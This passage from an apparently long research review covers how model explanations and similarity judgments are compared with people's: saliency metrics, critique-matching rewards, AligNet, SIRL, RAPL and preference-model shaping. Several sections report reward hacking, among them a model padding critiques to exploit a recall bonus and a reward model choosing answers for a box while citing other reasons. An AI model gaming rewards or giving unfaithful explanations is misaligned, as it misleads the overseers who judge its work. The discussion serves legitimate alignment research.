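| Faint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazy | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Swapped | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Four common scores disagree about which model's map is closest to the person's. Squared error adds up the squared differences between matching numbers. Cosine ignores the overall size of the numbers, and correlation also ignores any constant added to all of them. Structural similarity, a score from image processing, is

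[2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where μₓ and μᵧ are the averages of the two maps, σₓ² and σᵧ² their variances, and σₓᵧ their covariance. It penalises differences in average and contrast as well as in pattern. (In practice, programs compute it over small windows and add constants that prevent division by zero.)

| Score | Faint | Hazy | Swapped | Closest to the person's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
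| Squared error (lower is closer) | 45 | 64 | 32 | Swapped |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 | Faint |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Faint and hazy |
| Structural similarity | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Hazy |

Squared error gives the best score to the only map that gets the most important region wrong. Dividing each map by its total first would reverse that ranking, because the faint map would then be identical to the person's and the swapped map would be the furthest from it. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a score that includes this step and then adds up the smaller of the two values in each region. The hazy map would score 0.71 and the swapped map 0.67, so they would look almost equally good.

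None of these calculations uses the position of a region. Moving the highlight from the head to the neck changes the score as much as moving it to the far corner, unless the two maps overlap. The earth mover's distance, one of several alternatives that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists, instead measures how far the importance would have to move to turn one map into the other. Taking absolute values also removes the signs, so strong evidence for a species looks the same as strong evidence against it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) computes rank correlations both with and without absolute values.

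Some researchers report several scores together. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares models' maps with where people looked. It uses one score for whether the main areas match, another that heavily penalises differences in faint areas, and correlation for the overall pattern.

The same choice affects tests of whether a model's explanations are stable. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, review such tests, many of which measure the largest change in the explanation when the input x changes by no more than some radius r:

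max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of D(E(x′), E(x)).

Here E(x) is the explanation for x, and D measures how different two explanations are. If a small change in the photograph turned the person's map above into the faint one, the difference would be zero when measured by rank correlation but large when measured by straight-line distance.

The test also needs a measure of how similar two inputs are. Subhash and colleagues say stability matters because people assume an explanation for one input also applies to others they perceive as similar. But a limit on pixel distance doesn't identify those inputs. For example, shifting a photograph slightly sideways changes many pixel values a great deal, although people would hardly notice.

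### Checking the scores against people

*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) asked people which of two maps was more similar to a reference map, and their answers were consistent enough to train a new similarity score. The way the maps were displayed had an important effect on the answers, so a score trained on one color scheme may not match what people see in another. These maps predicted where people look in a picture rather than explaining a model's decisions, but both kinds of map are compared in the same way.

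A score can match how people see maps without predicting how they use them. Kim and colleagues checked three automatic scores for GradCAM's maps, all based on how well the highlighted area matched the object's location. The scores barely correlated with people's confidence in the model's predictions and had no meaningful relationship with which of four predictions people chose.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes instead that people compare such a map with the maps they would draw themselves for the correct label and for a wrong one. The closer match suggests to them which label the AI chose. On this account, resemblance to a human map helps people guess the AI's answer only if the AI and the person would highlight the same things for the same label.

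### Rewarding critiques that resemble a person's

Written explanations raise the same problem in training. A generative reward model critiques two answers and then picks one as better. Developers usually reward it only for the verdict, and with just two options, it can often pick the right answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model wrote that both were factually correct and chose one for its better structure. A human annotator preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

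The researchers measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explained their choices. They counted a critique as flawed if its points didn't match the human annotator's. By this measure, 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a specialized seven-billion-parameter model. The rates for mathematics problems were very low, because wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

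A critique that gives a good reason the annotator didn't mention also counts as flawed under this measure, so the percentages may be too high. To find out how well the measure works, the researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or not by hand and tried several automatic methods on them. In one, a language model judged the critique directly. In the others, it listed the points in the model's critique and in the human one, either all of them or only the core arguments, and compared the lists. The comparison used three standard scores:

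- **Recall** is the share of the human's points that the model also made.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's points that match a human point.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the number of critiques, out of 49, that each method classified correctly.

| Language model | Direct judgment | All points, recall | All points, F1 | Core arguments, recall | Core arguments, F1 |
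|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 46 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 36 |

Comparing critiques with a human one worked clearly better than judging them directly. The matching methods differ from one another by only a few critiques, too few to show that matching on core arguments works better than matching on all points. Gemini got 45 out of 49 right, an error rate of 8%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Errors could therefore account for a good part of the 26.10%, though probably not all of it.

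The direct judgments may also be less accurate than they appear. GPT-4o mini judged only 13 of the 49 critiques correctly, far fewer than expected from guessing. If it approved almost every critique, about 36 of them were flawed. Calling every critique flawed would then get about 36 right, as many as Gemini got by judging directly.

The researchers turned the matching score into a reward. A wrong verdict earned 0, and a right one earned 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score for core arguments was above 0.5. They had first tried recall, but the model learned to write more and more points, and its performance on other tests fell. Suppose the annotator made two points. A model that lists ten, including both of those, has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33 and it earns no bonus. F1 prevents this exploit but doesn't stop the model from repeating the same point, so the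 researchers instructed the language model that did the matching to check for repeats first.

Human critiques covered only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the reward. If it stayed fixed during training, its predictions became less accurate as the critiques changed, so the researchers kept updating it.

Training with the bonus improved a seven-billion-parameter model's verdicts on all seven tests. The published averages are 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, but the individual test scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2. The critiques also became more varied, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs instead of 1,633, with more words like "incorrect" and fewer like "comprehensive". We would expect this change in vocabulary whether the model had learned to find real faults or to write like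 the annotators.

A better test of the critiques is whether they help fix an answer. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise the answers using only the critiques. The revised programs solved 87.2% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a model trained on verdicts alone. In mathematics, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 67.0%. These tests check the final answer regardless of resemblance, so the reward seems to have made the critiques more useful, at least for code.

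### Does resemblance show that an explanation is right?

An explanation that resembles a human one isn't guaranteed to be correct about the thing it describes. It also isn't guaranteed to be faithful, which Subhash and colleagues define as capturing how the model really reached its decision.

The reward models described earlier had learned to prefer mathematics answers with the result in a box. Such a model might pick the boxed answer and write that the other one contains an arithmetic error. If the error is real, the critique is correct and may match a teacher's word for word, but it is not faithful, because the model chose the answer for its box. A critique that mentioned the box would be faithful but would get no credit from a score based on matching the teacher's critique.

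A test for faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a minimal test that compares the explanations from a trained network with those from a copy whose parameters are random. If the two are nearly the same, the explanation can't depend much on what the network learned. Hanawa and colleagues applied this test to their rules for picking similar cases. Cosine similarity over all of a network's layers picked an example of the same kind more often than cosine similarity over the final layer did (74% against 64%). But the all-layer rule failed the test, which the final-layer rule passed, so the more convincing examples depended less on the model.

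Liu and colleagues faced the same choice and used joint training, so one representation is used both to classify images and to find examples. A second network, trained only to imitate human similarity judgments, would have found examples that looked apt but had no connection with the prediction. They call this persuasion rather than justification. Even with joint training, a similar example shows only that the network encodes two images in much the same way. It doesn't reveal which features the network used, as the compressed bird photographs demonstrate.

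An explanation's resemblance to a person's is some evidence that it is correct if the person is reliable. On the 49 critiques, agreement with the human annotator predicted correctness well. Agreement with a layperson's explanation of an X-ray would predict it less well, and agreement with the annotator would not help to judge a critique of a fault that the annotator missed.

Resemblance between a model's reasons and an expert's also becomes weaker evidence once a developer trains for it. If a model gives an expert's reasons without being rewarded for it, one plausible explanation is that it relies on the same features of the case. After training on resemblance, it would give those reasons whether or not they affect its verdict. A more direct check is to change the critique, for example by removing the supposed error from it, and see whether the model still reaches the same verdict.

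## Can the gap be closed, and should it be?

Developers can narrow the gap by changing a model so that its similarity judgments agree better with people's, or by changing how they question people so that the answers fit what the learner assumes.

### Reweighting what a model already encodes

An early fix leaves the model unchanged and multiplies each of its representations by a matrix W. In the candy example, the right W converts the model's coordinates into the overseer's, so a penalty for stealing candy spreads mainly to phone theft.

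Nobody knows the right matrix W, so researchers fit it to people's odd-one-out choices, usually the THINGS judgments. The adjusted scores for image models in an earlier section came from this kind of fit. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, W has a million entries, so the fit needs a penalty to prevent overfitting. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that the usual penalty pulls every entry towards zero and, when strong, can make a model agree with people less than it did unmodified. They instead pull W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, so a strong penalty only restores the original geometry.

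A linear transform can only stretch, shrink and mix features that the model already computes. If the model gives two answers the same representation, no linear transform can separate them.

A better fit after the transform also doesn't prove that the underlying model was more human-like. Avitan and Golan tested this with 20 vision models:

1. They fitted a matrix for each model to 4.5 million human judgments.
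2. They picked one fitted model to play the part of the human and had it answer new triplets, with as much randomness as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 models to those simulated answers from scratch and checked which predicted held-out answers best.
4. They repeated this with each model in the human's role.

The method should have identified the model that produced the simulated answers every time. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80% of the time, and its errors consistently favored some models over others. Guessing would have succeeded 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but it can't decide between two models with similar scores. This limitation matters less to a developer who only wants to predict well what people will find alike.

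### AligNet: a teacher, a million images and many students

THINGS has millions of judgments but only 1,854 images. A powerful vision model trained directly on so few images quickly overfits them and forgets much of what it had learned, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a summary that accompanied AligNet's publication in *Nature*. AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, works around the shortage of images in three steps.

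1. **Fit a teacher.** The researchers freeze a strong image model, SigLIP-So400m, and fit a linear transform (plus a constant) to THINGS. The targets are probabilities instead of single choices. If people would split 60, 30 and 10 over the three possible pairs, the teacher learns that split and not just the winner.
2. **Generate triplets.** They run the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sort them into clusters. Each new triplet takes two images from one cluster and a third from another, and the teacher supplies a probability for each pair. This produces millions of human-like judgments about a million images.
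3. **Train students.** Other models then learn to give the same probabilities. A penalty on changes to their parameters helps them keep the finer distinctions they had already learned.

The loss in the third step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the images show a fox, a cat and a starfish, and the teacher assigns a probability of 67% to the fox and cat belonging together, 24% to the fox and starfish, and 9% to the cat and starfish. A student that swaps the first two probabilities has a loss of 0.44, which falls to 0 as its probabilities approach the teacher's. Lampinen and Greff show a similar case, a triplet of these three animals in which most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because of background color and texture.

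To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets compare broadly different categories, some require fine distinctions within one category, and some test where a category ends. The table gives the range of the models' scores, in percent. The last column shows how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others.

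| Comparison | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.09–57.38 | 65.70–68.56 | 61.92 |
| Within a category | 46.04–62.92 | 58.93–62.92 | 65.92 |
| Category boundaries | 70.37–93.67 | up to 93.24 | 89.21 |

The gains were largest on broad categories, where the worst model started barely above guessing. Some published figures are inconsistent. For example, the image classifier ViT-L has a reported gain of 0.62% at category boundaries, but its reported score falls from 93.67% to 93.24%. Discrepancies of that size are too small to undermine the result for broad categories.

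The students can beat the human figure because it measures how often a typical individual matches the majority, and a model that has learned the average of many people can do better. Suppose 62 people in 100 reject the starfish. One person's answer matches the majority about 62% of the time, but a model that always rejects it matches every time. On THINGS, each test answer comes from one person, so no model can beat the ceiling in this way. The teacher scored 61.7% there, against a ceiling of about 67%.

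The students' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. On broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. Two general-purpose models that accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same on Levels as the better vision models did before AligNet, or slightly higher, but clearly lower than the students.

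Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the new geometry helped with ordinary tasks. When classifiers had only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose on all four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify but people don't, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Before AligNet, one classifier placed lizards near plants of similar color and texture. Afterwards it placed them near other animals, so a single lizard became a more useful example of "animal".

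Feedback-based training needs this kind of generalization, but a student learns a strong teacher's knowledge along with the human judgments, and the comparison with unmodified students doesn't separate their effects. AligNet also uses one geometry for every context, a limitation that the context-sensitive model described earlier is meant to remove.

### Asking which behaviors are alike

The problem is harder in reward learning, because the items are behaviors and the features that matter may be few and hard to name. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask people to watch three recordings of a robot arm and pick the two most alike. Two movements that look different may both keep a coffee mug near the table and away from a laptop. If a person pairs them, the robot learns that these distances matter and that the exact path does not.

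Training uses the same kind of loss as the X-ray study in the previous section, but no recording serves as a fixed reference, so each of the two chosen recordings takes a turn. If P and Q are the chosen pair, N is the other recording and d is the squared distance between representations, the loss is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0).

With P at 0, Q at 2, N at −1 and a margin α of 1, the first term is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the second is 0. Training therefore pulls P and Q together and pushes N away from P. The robot then uses this shared representation to learn each person's preferences from their choices between two recordings. Two people who want opposite things from the robot may still express their preferences in terms of the same features.

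In simulations, representations trained on 100 to 1,000 similarity questions predicted the true features better than those from unsupervised learning or from an equal number of preference questions, provided there was enough data. For the robot arm, 100 questions were too few to help. A random representation often did better than one trained on preference questions. The preference-trained representation had apparently picked up features that only happened to coincide with the preferred behavior.

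In a smaller study with real people, ten participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions about two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The representation trained on their answers predicted those features with half the error of a random representation, and also predicted their preferences better. It worked about equally well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training.

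The random representation had used none of these 1,000 extra answers, so this comparison doesn't show that similarity questions are a better use of people's time than more preference questions. Some participants also struggled when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues had told them in advance which two features mattered, and admit that they had almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to recover.

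### Spending preferences on the representation

Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) derives similarity from users' preference rankings. Its developers later extended it to real robots. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, when its user wants it to hold the edges. If the user ranks video A above B and B above C, RAPL treats B as more similar to A than C is, and adjusts an image encoder to match.

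RAPL measures the distance between two videos by optimal transport, which matches the frames of one with the frames of the other so that the average distance between matched frames is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames. The first frames are 0.1 apart and the second frames are 0.2 apart, while the crossed pairs are 0.9 and 0.8 apart. Optimal transport then matches the frames in order, for an average distance of 0.15 instead of 0.85. The calculation doesn't enforce that order, so a video played backwards would be at distance zero from the original. Once the encoder is ready, the robot is rewarded for how close its behavior is to a video of preferred behavior.

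This is also a closeness reward, but it reduces two of the faults described in an earlier section. The metric comes from the user's own rankings, and in simulation the robot could match whichever of ten demonstrations was nearest, so the reward didn't depend on a single ideal.

In a simulated task where the user wants a robot arm to push objects together in a group, RAPL learned from 150 rankings and succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the rate for a robot trained on the true reward. Robots trained on the other learned rewards stayed near 10%. RAPL's success fell gradually with fewer rankings, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. An ordinary reward model improved only slightly with 300 rankings.

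The ordinary reward model didn't use the demonstrations, however, so part of RAPL's advantage may come from them. The demonstrations aren't enough on their own, because the same matching reward failed with five other encoders.

Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on 20 rankings from a person, had it produce 200 artificial rankings, and used those to adjust a real robot arm with DPO. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

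| Task | Before | Reward model, 20 rankings | Reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hold a bag by its edges | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials. Averaged over the three tasks, RAPL matched the hand-labelled rankings (0.67 each) with a fifth of the labels. Collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, so needing fewer labels saves useful time. But RAPL treats "similar" as "about as good", which ties the representation to one person's wishes. SIRL's representation can serve many people but requires far more questions.

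### What exists for language models

Repairs for language models are less developed. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports on a model trained to predict people's ratings of words, such as how strongly a word evokes a particular sense. The model's average similarity to the human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.41. Training on ratings in another language helped less, and training on questions and answers barely helped. The test measured much the same thing that the training rewarded, so the improvement is weak evidence of a wider change. The results do suggest that the form of the human data matters as well as its subject.

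In the comparison of 77 language models described earlier, Studdiford and colleagues found that the width of a model's internal layers predicted agreement with people better than its total size or the amount of training text did. Wider layers may help close the gap by leaving more room for the distinctions people make, but a correlation across existing models can't establish that.

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect the AligNet approach to carry over to text, though they didn't test this. Language models learn mainly to separate likely next words from one another, which may leave the relations between distant concepts poorly organized, much as in vision models. Training a reward model to score paraphrases equally is a similar fix, but it covers only one kind of similarity. The approach still needs a teacher model fitted to human judgments of how similar actions or answers are, since these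 are what overseers of language models compare.

### Changing the question instead of the model

Every method of learning from choices assumes some rule by which people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to follow the assumed rule, instead of changing the rule to match how people choose.

The participants compared short stretches of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. The most common assumption, called partial return, is that people prefer the stretch that earned more points. An alternative, called regret, is that they prefer the stretch that lost fewer points relative to the best possible play.

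The two models can make opposite predictions, as an invented case shows. The vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so perfect play is worth 50 − 10 = 40. In stretch A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for −2 points. In stretch B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for −3. Partial return is one point higher for A, so the logistic formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. But A leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, so its total can't exceed −2 + 37 = 35, a regret of 5. B has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that over 99% will choose B.

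The researchers tried showing each stretch's points or regret on screen, training people to calculate them, and rewording the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judging by partial return, and which reflected better decision-making to encourage judging by regret. Another experiment added chance to the game, which separates regret from a third rule based on the expected final result.

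| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Choices closer to the rule? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | yes | better |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
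| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | no | better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | slightly | better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | better |
| Question, game with chance | Expected result | 10 / 10 | not significantly | better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | not significantly | mixed |

The on-screen figures are only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training had clear effects but tired people. Those who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to master another reported more trouble concentrating, and their choices moved no closer to the rule. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to control. In the game with chance, the question meant to encourage the expected-result rule significantly moved people towards the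 regret rule instead. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual choices, many of them made by the same person, so the results are probably less certain than reported.

None of these experiments tested similarity judgments, but the same method could be applied to them. Tversky found that people's judgments of pairs depend on whether they are asked which pair is more similar or which is more different. A developer could ask overseers "Should the same rule apply to both?" instead of "Which two are most alike?", which could bring their answers closer to the judgment that training needs.

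One worry is that this shapes the overseer to suit the machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they leave people's goals alone and change only how people express them. They also suggest treating preference labels as survey responses, which always depend partly on the survey, and cite evidence that annotators change their answers when they know the answers will train a system.

Both points are fair, but the experiments can't confirm the first. Participants had learned the game's scoring from the researchers, so they brought no values of their own that the training could have altered. Training also removes a source of evidence, which the defense doesn't address. People's natural choices can reveal that the assumed rule is wrong, as they did in the control groups, where untrained participants already followed regret more closely than partial return. Once a developer has trained people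 to follow the rule, their labels will fit it whether or not the rule suits them.

### Does a more human-like model work better?

The transfer results for AligNet suggest that closing the gap helps, but the wider evidence is mixed. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained several image models on NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of artificial images. The images in a triplet show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, color or number of objects. Each triplet had six to ten raters, who all agreed on which two images were closer.

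| Task | Outcome after training on human judgments |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | better on 35 of 36 measures |
| Finding the same garment in other photographs | better for all six models |
| Estimating depth | better on 27 of 36 measures |
| Outlining objects | better on 16 of 20 measures |
| Classifying natural images | worse |

The gains in counting and the losses are both consistent with the training data. Many triplets differ in how many objects they show, which would help a model learn to count. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images from different fine-grained classes often look alike, so a model that learns to group images by appearance gets worse at telling them apart.

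The kind of judgment mattered as much as whether it came from a human. When Sundaram and colleagues trained on the same number of THINGS triplets, which compare concepts instead of appearance, their models got worse at counting and garment search. AligNet started from the same THINGS data and mostly improved its students. The two studies tested different tasks, but they also used different methods. AligNet trained its students on the human data indirectly, through a frozen teacher and a million new images. Some of the harm that Sundaram and colleagues found may therefore come from overfitting, which they showed can also hurt performance.

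The study closest to learning from feedback is less encouraging. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked 91 people to assign pictured objects as gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes. After each of 120 pictures, participants learned whether they had chosen correctly. The correct choice depended on a single hidden property, such as whether the object was metallic. In a second task, 82 people chose between two pictures 60 times to earn as many points as possible. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to apply what they had learned to new pictures.

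The researchers gave a simple linear learner the same pictures and feedback as people, using each of 86 models' representations as input, and measured how well its predictions on each trial matched people's choices. Models trained on images with captions took the top seven places in one task and the top six in the other. Three methods for making representations more human-like brought no consistent gain, and DreamSim, which also trains on NIGHTS, made the match worse. Another of the three, gLocal, should have had an advantage because it uses THINGS judgments, from which the researchers had also derived the hidden rules, but it helped only some models.

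Two of the methods raised the learner's accuracy on average. Because the rule was a human concept, an overseer may care more that the learner found it sooner than that it learned the way people do, mistakes included. The study did not test AligNet, but it shows that better agreement with people on similarity questions does not guarantee that a model will generalize from feedback as they do.

### When people's sense of likeness is the problem

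The first argument against copying human similarity judgments is that they are flawed. Sundaram and colleagues warn that people's judgments may carry social biases, that people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and that a narrow group of annotators can influence the model. Keeping only unanimous triplets, as NIGHTS does, removes noise, but it also removes the cases on which people really differ and keeps any bias that everyone shares. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that perfect agreement with people "may not always be desirable for a technical system".

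A stronger objection to closing the gap is that a model may distinguish things better than the people it is matched to. If an edible mushroom and a poisonous one look nearly the same, a layperson might put their similarity at 0.95. Under the simple kernel rule from the first section, a reward of +10 for recommending the edible one then gives +9.5 for recommending the poisonous one. A model that had learned to separate them by chemistry might put the similarity at 0.1, which gives only +1. Making that model agree with the layperson would make it more dangerous, even though its score would improve on every test of representational alignment.

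One possible solution is to collect similarity judgments from experts. A mycologist would tell the two mushrooms apart, and the X-ray study in the previous section might have come out differently with radiologists' judgments. This works only as long as some person knows at least as much as the model.

Another reply is that the layperson would not want the approval to spread either, once someone explained the poison. On this view, the target is which cases the overseer would want treated alike on reflection, not how alike they look at first glance. This answers the objection in principle but makes the target much harder to measure, because researchers have collected millions of quick judgments and very few considered ones.

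A developer can also use human similarity judgments only in the part of a system that needs them. In the RAPL simulations, the human-aligned encoder computed only the reward, while the network that controlled the robot used exact positions. A medical system could similarly predict outcomes from features that no doctor uses, but still apply a doctor's objection to the cases that the doctor would consider similar. The separation is incomplete, since whether an act is harmful often depends on the facts that the other part predicts. But it avoids imposing human similarity judgments on a model that has learned something better. The joint training described in the previous section takes the opposite approach when a model must explain itself through similar cases, because an example helps only if people can see the similarity.

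When a model disagrees with the overseer, it is still hard to tell whether the model is wrong or is using information the overseer lacks. A laboratory test can settle a disagreement about mushrooms, but no such test exists for questions of value, so the developer has to show the overseer the disputed pair, explain the difference that the model relies on and ask again. The second answer is only as good as the explanation. In the HIVE studies, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions that were explained to them, so an overseer who comes to agree with the model may have learned something or may only have been persuaded.
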